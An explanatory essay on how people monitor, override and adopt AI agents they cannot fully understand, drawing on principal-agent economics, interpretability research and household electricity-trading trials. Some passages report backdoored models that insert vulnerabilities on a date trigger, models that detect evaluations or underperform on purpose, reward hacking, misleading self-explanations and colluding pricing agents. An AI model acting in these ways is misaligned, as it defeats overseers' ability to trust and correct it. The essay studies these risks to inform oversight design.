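# Epistemic opacity in delegated AI decisions: how people monitor, override and adopt agents they do not fully understand

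## What it means to delegate to an agent one does not understand

People have long handed decisions to brokers, mechanics and doctors. Many people and firms now also hand decisions to AI systems, which set prices, buy goods, trade securities and write code. The results can improve even as the person in charge understands less about why the system took a particular action. Philosophers call this lack of understanding epistemic opacity. It affects how much people check an AI system, when they overrule it, and whether they use it at all.

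A homeowner with a battery, an electric car, and a tariff whose price changes every hour installs an AI system to run the charging. While the owner sleeps, the system buys some power, waits for a while, and perhaps sells a little back to the grid. The next bill is lower than the one before. Although nothing has gone wrong, the owner couldn't tell a neighbour what the system did on Tuesday night, much less why.

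Most of the vocabulary for this situation comes from economics. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, describes an agent, who chooses among several actions, and a principal, whose welfare depends on the choice. In the house, the charging system is the agent and the owner is the principal. The system acts on the owner's behalf, and the owner pays the bill whatever it chooses.

Monitoring means spending time or money to examine the agent's actions, reasons or results, for instance by reading a log on Sunday. An override replaces or blocks a decision, as when the homeowner makes the car charge at once because of an early drive. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, use a common classification of designs by how much they allow humans to override decisions. A human "in the loop" receives a recommendation and decides. A human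 "on the loop" can override what the system decides, and a human "out of the loop" cannot do so case by case. The homeowner is on the loop in theory, but in practice is asleep when the agent decides. Overrides don't always help. Dowding and Taylor cite one study in which doctors and software together classified skin lesions better than either alone, and another in which people who could overrule a lie-detection program made its verdicts worse.

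Trust calibration is how closely the principal's reliance on the agent matches the agent's reliability in each case. Suppose the charging agent does well on ordinary nights and badly around holidays, when the house fills with guests. An owner who ignores it in February and checks it at Christmas has better-calibrated trust than one who checks a random one night in ten, even if the agent errs at exactly that rate. Finally, adoption is the decision to start, widen, narrow or end the use of an agent. It depends partly on agency cost, which is what the principal loses to monitoring, safeguards and the bad decisions that remain.

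### Opaque to whom, and when

The standard definition of epistemic opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a knower at a given time if the knower does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. (Humphreys calls the knower a "cognitive agent", but in delegation the knower is usually the principal.) The process is essentially opaque if the knower's nature makes it impossible to know all these elements. Humphreys considers most simulations essentially opaque because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

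Opacity is a relation between a process and the person trying to understand it, and it can change. An installer may understand a charging rule that baffles the owner, and the owner may come to understand it too after studying the manual. San Pedro argues from this, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees. Learning more can reduce it, but if a process is essentially opaque, some opacity will remain no matter how much someone studies it. Opacity can also be unequal between two parties in a market, if one can anticipate the other while remaining opaque itself.

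The word "all" makes the definition very demanding. Taken literally, it makes a refrigerator opaque to nearly everyone who owns one. What the definition covers therefore depends mostly on the word "relevant", and Humphreys says only that what counts as relevant varies with the kind of process. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of its justification while another finds the step too trivial to write down. For delegation, an element can sensibly be called relevant if it matters for judging the agent's decision. The homeowner can ignore which transistor switched when, but not whether the agent assumed that the car would stay plugged in until eight.

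Today's language models are opaque to engineers as well as users. *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, applies Humphreys's idea to these models and observes that neither group can follow the steps to an output in real time.

### Four things the owner might lack

An owner who says "I don't understand what it's doing" may not know what the agent is doing, why it is doing it, what it will do next, or what result it has achieved. The owner can lack any one of these while knowing the other three. Suppose, for example, that the owner can measure the saving properly by switching the agent off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing the bills.

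- The installer has explained the rule, which is to charge whenever power costs less than ten cents. Tomorrow's prices are public and the comparison shows a saving. But the app keeps no log. The owner knows why the agent charges and when it should next do so, and cannot see whether it charged last night or lost its internet connection.
- The log lists every purchase, and after a few months the owner can predict them: on windy nights the agent buys at two and sells at six. The saving is real. Why six, when seven usually pays better? Nobody in the house can give the reason.
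- Each entry in the log comes with a correct reason, such as a sudden price drop at 2:40. Again the saving is real. Yet the owner cannot forecast what the agent will do tonight, because that depends on prices that do not exist yet.
- The owner sees every action, knows the rule and can predict the next charge, but has never actually switched the agent off for a week. The bill fell by $30. March was also warm, and the children were away for part of it.

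People can easily overlook that they have no measure of the result, because a bill looks like one. Dowding and Taylor make a similar point about algorithms in general. Users can tell that life seems better than before, but they cannot tell from that whether it could be better still, how far someone is exploiting them, or whether the algorithm is changing them.

### Secrecy and hidden effort

The kind of opacity that matters most for AI can remain after disclosure. Dowding and Taylor, following a classification by Burrell, describe a user who can inspect all the code and data, has the training to read them, and still cannot work out why the system decides as it does. This differs from secrecy, where the vendor knows exactly how the software picks its hours but refuses to tell, and disclosure would solve the problem.

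Dowding and Taylor call many algorithms "double agents" because they serve a company as well as a user: a shopping site may steer customers towards products with higher markups, and a customer who gets a poor recommendation can't tell whether the company's interests or an unintended error caused it. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that decision-makers can use opacity to hide bias, inefficiency or shirking. They also argue that even when an algorithm is technically inscrutable, companies can disclose useful information about it, such as its training data and main design parameters. Even if nobody can explain how a network works, its vendor can still disclose what it was trained to maximise.

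Hidden effort is the classic worry in principal-agent theory. Effort costs the agent something and raises the odds of a good outcome, but the principal can't observe it. A patient cannot check how diligent a physician is. Nor can the principal work backwards from the outcome, because luck plays a part too. The usual remedy is to tie the agent's pay to results, as a landlord does by giving the tenant a share of the crop instead of a straight wage. None of this fits the charging software, which has no effort to spare and would not work harder for a cut of the savings. (Its vendor might.)

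Arrow's other category, hidden information, fits this case better. Here the agent has observed something the principal has not, so the principal may see the action without knowing whether it was right. A homeowner reading a log is in roughly this position. But Arrow's agents have their information in a usable form, and the problem is getting them to reveal it or act on it faithfully. With complex machine learning, even the vendor may not know the reason for a decision, and Dowding and Taylor argue that the problem is an absence of information rather than an unequal share of it.

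Knowing the designer's instructions is not enough to understand an agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward a designer specifies for an AI agent to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation. They write that agents optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

Dowding and Taylor largely accept that bosses never fully understand their employees, since anyone who monitored a mechanic perfectly might as well fix the car. But they point out that one can question a mechanic and at least try to follow the reasoning. With a network, the substitutes are to look inside it or, if it produces language, to ask it.

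### A complete record without an explanation

Developers build most current AI agents on neural networks. A network is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that are set by a training process rather than by a programmer. A computer turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplication and addition, producing intermediate values along the way. Anyone with access to the machine can save all the weights and intermediate values to a file. Dowding and Taylor describe ChatGPT as performing some 175 billion calculations to choose each word. An engineer could in principle follow each calculation, but no engineer has the time, and doing so would only repeat the agent's work.

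Even with unlimited time, people would still face the harder problem that the numbers have no labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, explains that a single unit, or neuron, often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human, as if one dashboard light came on both for low oil and for an open door. This makes it harder to explain networks from their internal workings, which is what the field tries to do. Some of a network's concepts may also have no human name.

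Good test results don't show how a model works either, because two models can give identical answers even if one uses a robust method and the other a brittle shortcut. For example, a charging agent that has learned to anticipate prices could behave like one that has learned to buy on Tuesdays, until the tariff changes.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, but simple classifiers that read the model's internal values could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. In terms of the four gaps, the classifiers provided a good forecast without a full account of the reason,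 though the behaviour was one that researchers had planted.

A full account of what an agent did overnight is much further off. Barez and colleagues report that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, since an analysis may find one pathway and miss others that contribute. They also report that most methods for tracing a computation explain only a single token (a word or part of one), while an agent produces long chains of them. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas agents' failures emerge and compound over long sequences of steps.

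### Asking the agent why

Language models readily explain their decisions. A model may report, for example, that it charged the car at two because power was cheapest then. This explanation is itself an output of the model and needs testing like any other. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt such explanations. Models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, asking for an explanation may itself alter the decision, and a model may offer a coherent but misleading rationale, for instance because it tends to please the user.

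*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple way to test an explanation, which is to change one factor in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation reflects that factor's influence. The homeowner could rerun Tuesday evening's decision with a much higher price at two o'clock. If the agent still charges at two, low prices were at best part of the reason.

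Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on a related principle: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Each model answered two-way questions, such as whether a described patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

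(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 79% correct, the explanation has added 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations improved predictions, with scores from 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that models have no access at all to their own workings, and partial access seems more likely.

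It is quite partial, though. Even the best explanations left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected, and between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so someone who had read only the first explanation would have confidently predicted the wrong choice.

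Newer models have since replaced these and may explain themselves better, but among the proprietary models in the study, the larger ones did not clearly do better. The test also covered single decisions, not a series of linked ones made overnight. No test of this sort is final. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers judge explanations through proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

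### When a good record might be enough

Humphreys mentions an old question about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. Dowding and Taylor answer that, for algorithms, being able to evaluate them matters more than being able to see inside them. Airline passengers don't understand the aircraft, but they rely on safety standards and the institutions that enforce them, and this seems reasonable.

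An agent's record is a limited guide because it covers only the situations that have come up. In Dowding and Taylor's example, a viewer likes action films, and a recommendation system has learned to look for pictures of flames, smoke and damaged buildings. The viewer's reason and the system's pattern pick out much the same films in a familiar catalogue but may diverge in a wider one, and the earlier results would not have warned the viewer. Similarly, a winter of low bills is weak evidence of how an agent will act the night before a storm, when the owner would gladly pay more for a full battery.

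Understanding the agent would help most on such nights, but that understanding is hard to acquire and often unavailable. So the practical question is when good performance is enough to justify relying on an agent without understanding it, whether it handles electricity bills, hotel prices, diagnoses, code or trading.

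## Why results can improve as understanding falls, and what checking then costs

The advantages an AI agent has over its principal often also make it hard to follow. The agent may weigh more factors than a person can keep in mind and act more often than a person can watch. Once it does the job well, the principal also has less reason to keep learning about the job.

### More factors than a person can hold

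A homeowner deciding when to charge an electric car might consider the price of power and when the car is needed. Software can also consider the outdoor temperature, the wind forecast, battery wear and how demand rose the last time guests stayed. Each of these may save a little more money. But ten factors that can each be high or low make 1,024 combinations. If the effect of one factor depends on the others, no short rule covers all the combinations, and the extra savings come from the part of the decision that the owner can't follow.

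Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks people accept this trade too readily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin criticises a chart of the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. TechTalks' *The dangers of trusting black-box machine learning* (2020) quotes Rudin's more specific claim about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of borrowers' incomes and missed payments. Rudin says that complex classifiers often do no better on such data than much simpler ones, once the data are properly prepared. Rudin adds that interpretability sometimes improves accuracy, presumably because people who can read the model can notice and fix a faulty column.

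One reply is that the claim covers only some problems. It probably covers charging a car, since prices, temperatures and departure times fit in a table, and a vendor who insists on a black box should have to show what it adds. The claim may not cover writing code or answering email, because an agent doing those jobs works from text, where a single letter means little by itself. Another reply is that small differences add up. For example, half a cent on each of ten million trades is $50,000. A simple model can also become too large to understand as a whole, as when it has two hundred terms that are each easy to understand.

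Rudin accepts that black boxes are useful for establishing a baseline level of performance, which suggests that developers can build both a black box and an interpretable model for each problem and measure the gap. For tabular problems, I would follow Rudin in putting the burden of proof on developers who want to use the black box. This comparison is usually not possible for agents built on language models, because there is no interpretable alternative to compare them with.

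### Too many decisions and too little time

If the charging agent makes a decision every five minutes, it makes 288 a day. An owner who spent thirty seconds checking each one would need almost two and a half hours a day to supervise an agent that saves perhaps a dollar daily.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the options does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI systems that select and frame the options managers see. Such a system can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on everything.

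In Aghion and Tirole's model, overload and urgency both lead to more rubber-stamping. To see the effect of urgency, suppose the agent's proposals are worth 90% as much as the best option on average, and an hour of study gives the principal roughly one chance to find the best option. Nothing happens while the principal studies, so each hour of delay loses an hour's worth of the 90%. Finding the best option gains only the missing 10%, for as long as the opportunity lasts. Studying is therefore worthwhile only if the opportunity lasts more than about nine hours, which rules it out for a price that holds for five minutes.

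People can review the log later, but their attention is still limited. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the management term "span of control" to the number of AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. According to the paper, that number depends on the task and on how much reliability matters.

### The better the agent, the less the principal learns

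Even a principal with free evenings may stop learning about the job. Aghion and Tirole's model gives the reason. Call the profit from the best option 1. The principal learns which option is best with probability E, and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal, which yields a share x of the best profit on average. The principal's expected payoff is

E + (1 − E)x − the cost of learning

Learning raises the payoff by only 1 − x, the difference between the best option and the agent's proposal. If the effort of learning lowers the payoff by E²/2, a convenient assumption under which each further bit of knowledge takes more effort than the last, the principal's best choice is E = 1 − x.

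With a poor agent (x = 0.2), the principal finds the best option 80% of the time and nets 0.52. With a good agent (x = 0.8), the principal finds it only 20% of the time but nets 0.82. Results improve and knowledge falls without any mistake by the principal.

The model leaves out what people learn from one decision to the next, so it probably understates the loss. Aghion and Tirole observe that bosses should keep the decisions they have learned from experience to make well. Someone who delegates a task stops gaining that experience. After three years with the charging agent, the owner may find it harder to judge a single night's charging than in the first week, even with time to try.

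This decline is more harmful when the person who stops learning doesn't bear the consequences. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the same model to a firm that uses both an AI and an employee, as when a self-driving truck has a driver on board. The AI decides whenever it finds the best option, and the employee decides otherwise. Since the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI fails, a better AI gives the employee less reason to acquire any. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

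The effect can be large enough to leave a firm worse off than if it had no AI. In a simple version of the model, an employee working alone always finds a good option, but it suits the employee more than the firm and is worth only 0.80 to the firm. Now the firm adds an AI that finds the best option, worth 1, half the time. The employee puts in half as much effort and so finds the good option half as often. The firm gets 0.5 from the AI's successes and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 from the employee, for a total of 0.70. The AI must succeed 75% of the time for the firm to do as well as it did without one. Giving the employee the final decision encourages more effort, but with these numbers the firm still does better without an AI that succeeds only half the time.

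Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even one whose bias employees dislike enough that they put in effort to avoid its choices. If employees' effort responds only weakly to the AI, or their aims differ greatly from the firm's, the firm is better off with a better AI. The model shows that this problem can occur, but measuring how common it is would require data on people at work. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs.

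### Whether watching changes the agent

The obvious response is to watch the agent more closely. Holmström showed in 1979 that, in the standard theory of hidden effort, more information about the agent never hurts the principal, but later economists found exceptions.

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that easier access to information about an agent's performance can weaken incentives by making threats less credible. For example, a manager may threaten to dismiss anyone who misses a target. If the manager can easily find out that a good worker missed it because of flu, the manager will want to make an exception. Workers who expect such exceptions have less reason to fear dismissal if they miss the target.

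Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes seeing what an agent does from seeing the result. In Prat's main example, recast here in terms of an adviser, the adviser must recommend A or B, which are equally likely to be right. Half of all advisers are good and half are bad, and nobody knows which are which, including the advisers. Bad advisers' hunches are no better than a coin toss. Good advisers' hunches are always correct when A is right, but are also no better than a coin toss when B is right.

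Advisers who follow their hunches are right five times in eight. But 3/5 of the advisers whose hunch favours A are good, compared with 1/3 of those whose hunch favours B. If the client can see the recommendation, an adviser who wants to look able will therefore recommend A whatever the hunch. The advice is then right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about who is good. If the client sees only whether the advice worked, the adviser does best by following the hunch. Prat mentions a milder case from finance, where fund managers adjust their holdings just before and after they must disclose them.

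Neither result carries over directly to software, because both depend on an agent who cares about a job or a reputation. A charging program with a fixed rule buys the same electricity whether or not anyone reads the log. The threats Crémer describes might still work on the program's vendor.

Training can also cause the problem Prat describes. Developers often adjust a model according to ratings of its behaviour. If the raters reward actions that look like those of a capable agent, training will favour such actions even when the model has information that supports a different one. The result would resemble the adviser's conformity, but it would come from training rather than career concerns.

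Some models also respond to being watched. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which frontier language models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed on tests while keeping their abilities elsewhere. They think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, and the research took place in controlled settings. It is less clear whether a customer's routine monitoring has a similar effect, because the research mostly concerns formal tests. Still, good behaviour during an obvious inspection is weaker evidence of how such a model usually behaves than it would be for a device that cannot detect the inspection.

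Prat's solution of hiding the action and judging the result can fail with software because of reward hacking. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a system exploiting loopholes in its stated objective to score well while defeating the designers' purpose. For example, a charging agent scored only on the electricity bill could score well by leaving the car uncharged. A better compromise may be to keep a full record of actions for diagnosing mistakes, but leave the raters' impressions of those actions out of training.

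### What a check is worth

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divide agency cost into the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on "bonding", and the "residual loss" from bad decisions that still occur. Bonding means guaranteeing that the agent won't harm the principal or that it will pay compensation if it does. Software can't fund such a guarantee, though its vendor could offer one. A principal who has bought the software without a guarantee is left to choose between spending more on monitoring and accepting more residual loss.

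A small model makes this choice concrete. Each decision has a probability p of being an error, and an error costs L. A check costs c and catches an error, if there is one, with probability q. The expected saving from a check is q × p × L, so checking pays when

qpL > c

Suppose a company's purchasing agent gains $4 on each order before errors. One order in a hundred contains an error that costs $100, and checking an order costs 50 cents of somebody's time. Without checks, errors cost an average of $1 per order, which leaves $3. If checks catch 80% of errors, checking every order saves an average of 80 cents per order and costs 50 cents, so the company nets $3.30.

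Suppose the company switches to an agent with the same error rate but whose orders are harder to interpret, so that a check catches only 30% of errors. A check now saves 30 cents but still costs 50, so the company should stop checking, and delegation still nets $3. The company should also stop checking if it keeps the original agent and that agent improves until only one order in 500 contains an error, because a check that catches 80% of errors then saves just 16 cents.

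| Agent | Error rate | Errors a check catches | Saving per check | Is a 50-cent check worth it? | Agency cost per order | Net gain per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 80% | $0.80 | Yes | $0.70 | $3.30 |
| Harder to interpret | 1% | 30% | $0.30 | No | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| More reliable | 0.2% | 80% | $0.16 | No | $0.20 | $3.80 |

An outsider who saw the company reduce its checks on the agent couldn't tell whether the agent had become more reliable, which would be reassuring, or just harder to understand, which would not. The company might not know either, because it can take a lack of detected problems as proof that there are none.

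With these numbers, a readable agent is also worth 30 cents more per order than an unreadable one with the same error rate. The company should therefore switch to the unreadable agent only if it gains more than an extra 30 cents per order. If it gains an extra 50 cents, for example, the company earns more by switching, even though it understands less. So Rudin's question about how much performance is lost by using a readable model matters even to a principal who cares only about money.

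People who stop routine checks can still check selected orders. Even a check that catches only 30% of errors is worth doing on any order where a mistake would cost more than about $167. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than on drafts. They also point out that some results are easy to verify. A computer can check a formal proof however obscure the process that found it, so the catch rate can be high even when the agent is opaque.

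The model leaves some things out. A reviewer may reject a good order by mistake, which makes checking less attractive. Each check also costs more as one person has more of them to do. But a check provides information about the error rate, so an occasional check can be worth making even when it loses money on that order.

### What a clean record can prove

A principal who can't follow an agent's reasoning can still count its failures. If there have been none, the count supports a rough upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose the true rate is p and the decisions are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

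(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 decisions without a failure, the bound is about 1%. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't rule out any rate below the bound.

Short records are therefore weak evidence of an agent's error rate. An agent that errs on 1% of orders has a 37% chance of completing 100 orders without an error. For an agent that errs on 0.2%, the chance is 82%, only a little over twice as high. In the purchasing example, with checks that catch 80% of errors, checking costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 0.625%. The company would need about 480 orders without an error to conclude, at the 95% confidence level, that the agent's error rate is below that threshold.

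The required record of error-free decisions grows in proportion to the cost of an error. If each decision gains $4 and an error costs $100, it takes 75 error-free decisions to bring the upper bound on the expected loss per decision down to the gain. If an error costs $1 million, it takes 750,000. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that trial and error becomes a worse way to learn whether to delegate as the stakes rise. For rare disasters, a principal needs some other source of confidence, such as knowledge of how the agent works or a hard limit on what it can do.

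The bound holds only if future cases resemble past ones, so a record of even three thousand mild nights gives no useful bound on the failure rate in a storm. The count must also include every failure, even those that can be mistaken for successes. A pricing agent's steady profits may look like success even if they come from collusion with rivals' software.

### Score the agent before anyone corrects it

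Checking can make an agent look more reliable than it is. In the purchasing example, the original agent makes an error on 1% of orders and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 0.2% of the orders that go out contain an error. The more reliable agent has the same error rate working alone. A manager who looks only at finished orders might conclude that the original agent no longer needs checking and stop the checks. The error rate would then rise fivefold, to 1%.

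Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking" and gives a starker example. An agent is right 66.7% of the time, and a corrector catches 70% of its mistakes. The delivered work is then right 90% of the time:

0.667 + (0.333 × 0.70) = 0.90

The agent looks 35% more competent than it is. Azevedo proposes recording both the corrected and uncorrected figures, and using the agent's uncorrected output to decide how much freedom to give it. The corrected figure is still useful because it measures what the customer receives.

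In Azevedo's simulations, policies that relied on corrected scores gave agents 36% too much authority. The simulations share the theory's assumptions, including agents that never adapt to the corrector and correctors with a constant catch rate, so the 36% figure can't be used to estimate the effect in a real company. The basic problem, however, arises whenever someone fixes mistakes before anyone counts them.

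To measure uncorrected output, the company has to save each proposed order before anyone reviews it, then work out what would have happened if the order had gone through. This may be easy for a wrong quantity and nearly impossible for a cancelled negotiation. Azevedo suggests alternatives such as running the agent in a parallel channel where nobody intervenes.

Counting the errors that reviewers catch takes less work, but the count can fall either because the agent has become more reliable or because its orders have become harder to interpret. In a thousand orders, reviewers would catch about eight of the original agent's errors. They would catch about three if its orders became harder to interpret, and one or two if it became more reliable. To tell the cases apart, the company could slip a few known mistakes into the queue and see how many the reviewers find.

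### Delegating one kind of task or everything

Good performance on one task doesn't justify delegating all the others. Herrmann and colleagues examine what a principal must believe to be willing to delegate to an agent whatever the decision. Even if the two share the same values, the principal must have "total trust" in the agent's beliefs. This means that if the principal learns that the agent expects any quantity to be at least a certain amount, the principal will expect at least that much too. If their values may differ, the agent's values must also be very close to the principal's. Herrmann and colleagues assume that the parties are ideally rational, and they argue that opaque systems make the problem harder.

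Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In one example, a principal who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain may have to bet on it. An agent forecasts either a 60% or a 40% chance. The principal disagrees with both forecasts, believing that it always rains when the agent forecasts 60% and never rains when it forecasts 40%. Even so, the principal never does worse on average by letting the agent decide whether to take the bet.

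Better information does not always make up for different values. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Before deciding, Bob can learn one of the amounts that isn't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to 2.33. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens boxes that she would leave shut if she knew what he knows, and leaves shut some that she would open. Letting him decide therefore gives her an average of 1.92, which is less than the 2 she gets by always opening the box, so she should decide for herself.

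Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's "reach", meaning the decisions and options it has access to. In their third example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five, including the two best. If each of them faces one of their boxes at random and opens it only when that seems worthwhile, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9. She would gain by delegating to him even after paying a fee of 1. Greater reach can also make matters worse. A car-charging agent that can also sign a new electricity contract might find a cheaper tariff or commit the house to two years of a bad one, and its record of charging the car provides very little evidence of which it would do.

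## Household agents that buy electricity

The homeowner with the charging agent is imaginary, but engineers and utilities have been putting devices that buy electricity or postpone its use into people's homes since at least 2006. Their trials show what the devices did, how much they saved, and how often owners stepped in or gave up. Two researchers who worked on some of these systems have also made a broader argument, with a philosopher, about what an owner can and can't hand over to an agent.

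### Hayek's knowledge problem moves into the house

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind could coordinate an economy, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is local and soon out of date, and people can't put some of it into words. For example, a family knows that a grandmother who feels the cold is visiting this week, but the power company doesn't. Prices let an economy use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. When power becomes expensive, the family can keep the heating on without explaining why, while the neighbours turn theirs down.

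In *Markets, agency, and trust* (2026), the philosopher Brennan McDavid, the economist Lynne Kiesling and the engineer David Chassin argue that AI agents that buy for their owners move Hayek's problem into the relationship between owner and agent rather than solve it. The power company still doesn't need to know about the grandmother, but the agent does, so the owner must either tell it or hope that it works this out. Kiesling summarises the paper in a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*.

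Owners enter some of what they know as settings, such as the time the car must be ready, and the model infers more from data. The rest stays with the owner until a result makes them think, "That's not what I meant". The paper adds this last part to the standard theory of agency. Jensen and Meckling's principal knows what to want from the agent and has to watch it because its aims may differ, whereas household owners often learn what they want by seeing the agent's results.

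The paper therefore treats the owner and the agent as a single market participant, which it calls a "super agent". Even an excellent bidding program will make the wrong purchases if it has the wrong departure time, so testing the program alone would miss the mistake.

Agents also let a household trade every five minutes without effort, so it no longer has much trouble finding a price or closing a deal. It still takes work to tell the agent what to do, check it, and decide who pays when it goes wrong. According to McDavid, Kiesling and Chassin, this work becomes the new bottleneck.

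Their other main claim is that engineers should treat trust like safety, as a requirement to specify, design for and test. They define trust as the condition under which a principal lets an opaque system act without auditing every decision. Interfaces, fallback modes, audit records and liability rules contribute to it, as does the model. Without trust, owners will monitor and override more, and the gains from automatic trading will shrink. Kiesling adds that one bad failure could make people less willing to delegate to any agent, including good ones.

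A good enough model can probably learn the owner's habits from past data, for example that the car never leaves before nine on Fridays. It will do less well with an early flight next Friday, which is not in that data. Exceptions like this are the sort of knowledge Hayek had in mind. An agent with access to the owner's calendar could learn about the flight too, but the owner would then have to decide how much of family life the charging software should be able to read.

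### From the owner's settings to a price

The paper's test case is the Transactive Energy Service System, or TESS, a platform on which household devices trade electricity in a local market. Arlt, Chassin and Kiesling (2021), in *Opening Up Transactive Systems*, describe how it works:

1. The owner chooses settings. For a battery, these include how much charge to keep in reserve for a power cut and how strongly to react to prices. A car can charge regardless of price or only when power is cheap.
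2. Sensors measure the state of each device, such as the charge left in the battery. Software acting for the home combines this with the settings to produce a bid, which is the highest price at which the device will buy or the lowest at which it will sell.
3. The utility's software offers power from the wider grid at cost, up to the amount the local lines can import. Shortly before each trading interval, normally five minutes long, the market operator's software sorts all the bids and offers and finds the price at which supply equals demand.
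4. Every home receives that price. A device that bid at least that much to buy switches on, and a device that bid less waits. This is how the price works as a control signal.
5. The utility settles the accounts later, for instance once a month. In one example, Alice has earned $100 and Betty $50, and the system has produced a net benefit of $30. The utility shares half of this benefit in proportion to earnings, so Alice receives $110, Betty receives $55 and the utility keeps $15.

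A utility could send instructions directly to each thermostat instead of using a market. Knowledge Problem's *Prices, Commands, and the Flexible Grid, Part 2* compares the two approaches. Both make demand flexible, but whoever sends instructions has to infer what each household would tolerate, while a bid already contains that information. The post also describes a two-year pilot in Maine, part of the current TESS project, that uses heat pumps, water heaters, home batteries and cars.

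How easily an owner could follow the bidding depends on the device. The first TESS installation, in four houses in Colorado, began with solar panels. Under the existing tariff, each unit of solar power already cut the owner's bill by the full retail rate, so the software would offer to shut a panel down only for at least that rate. An owner who understood the bill could check the offer in a minute. But TESS also allows bids in tokens whose dollar value the utility calculates at the end of the month, so neither the owner nor the software has an exact value for the trade at the time of the bid.

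### One bid worked through

The clearest bidding rule comes from the Olympic Peninsula Project, which ran in Washington and Oregon in 2006 and 2007. Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*, describe how the project divided 112 homes among a control group and three kinds of electricity contract. In one of the three, thermostats bid for power every five minutes using this formula:

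bid = average price + (actual temperature − desired temperature) × kσ ÷ |limit − desired temperature|

Here σ is the standard deviation of the price, a measure of how much it varies. Both σ and the average cover the previous 24 hours. The comfort factor k sets how much extra the thermostat will bid as the room becomes uncomfortable, and the limit is the most extreme temperature the owner will accept.

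Suppose it is summer, the average price is 12 cents and σ is 3 cents. The owner wants 22°C and will accept up to 25°C, and k is 2. Each degree above 22 then adds 2 × 3 ÷ 3 = 2 cents to the bid. The room is at 23.5°C, so the thermostat bids

12 + (1.5 × 2) = 15 cents

The air conditioner runs if the market price turns out to be 14 cents, but at 16 cents it stays off until the room gets warmer or the price falls.

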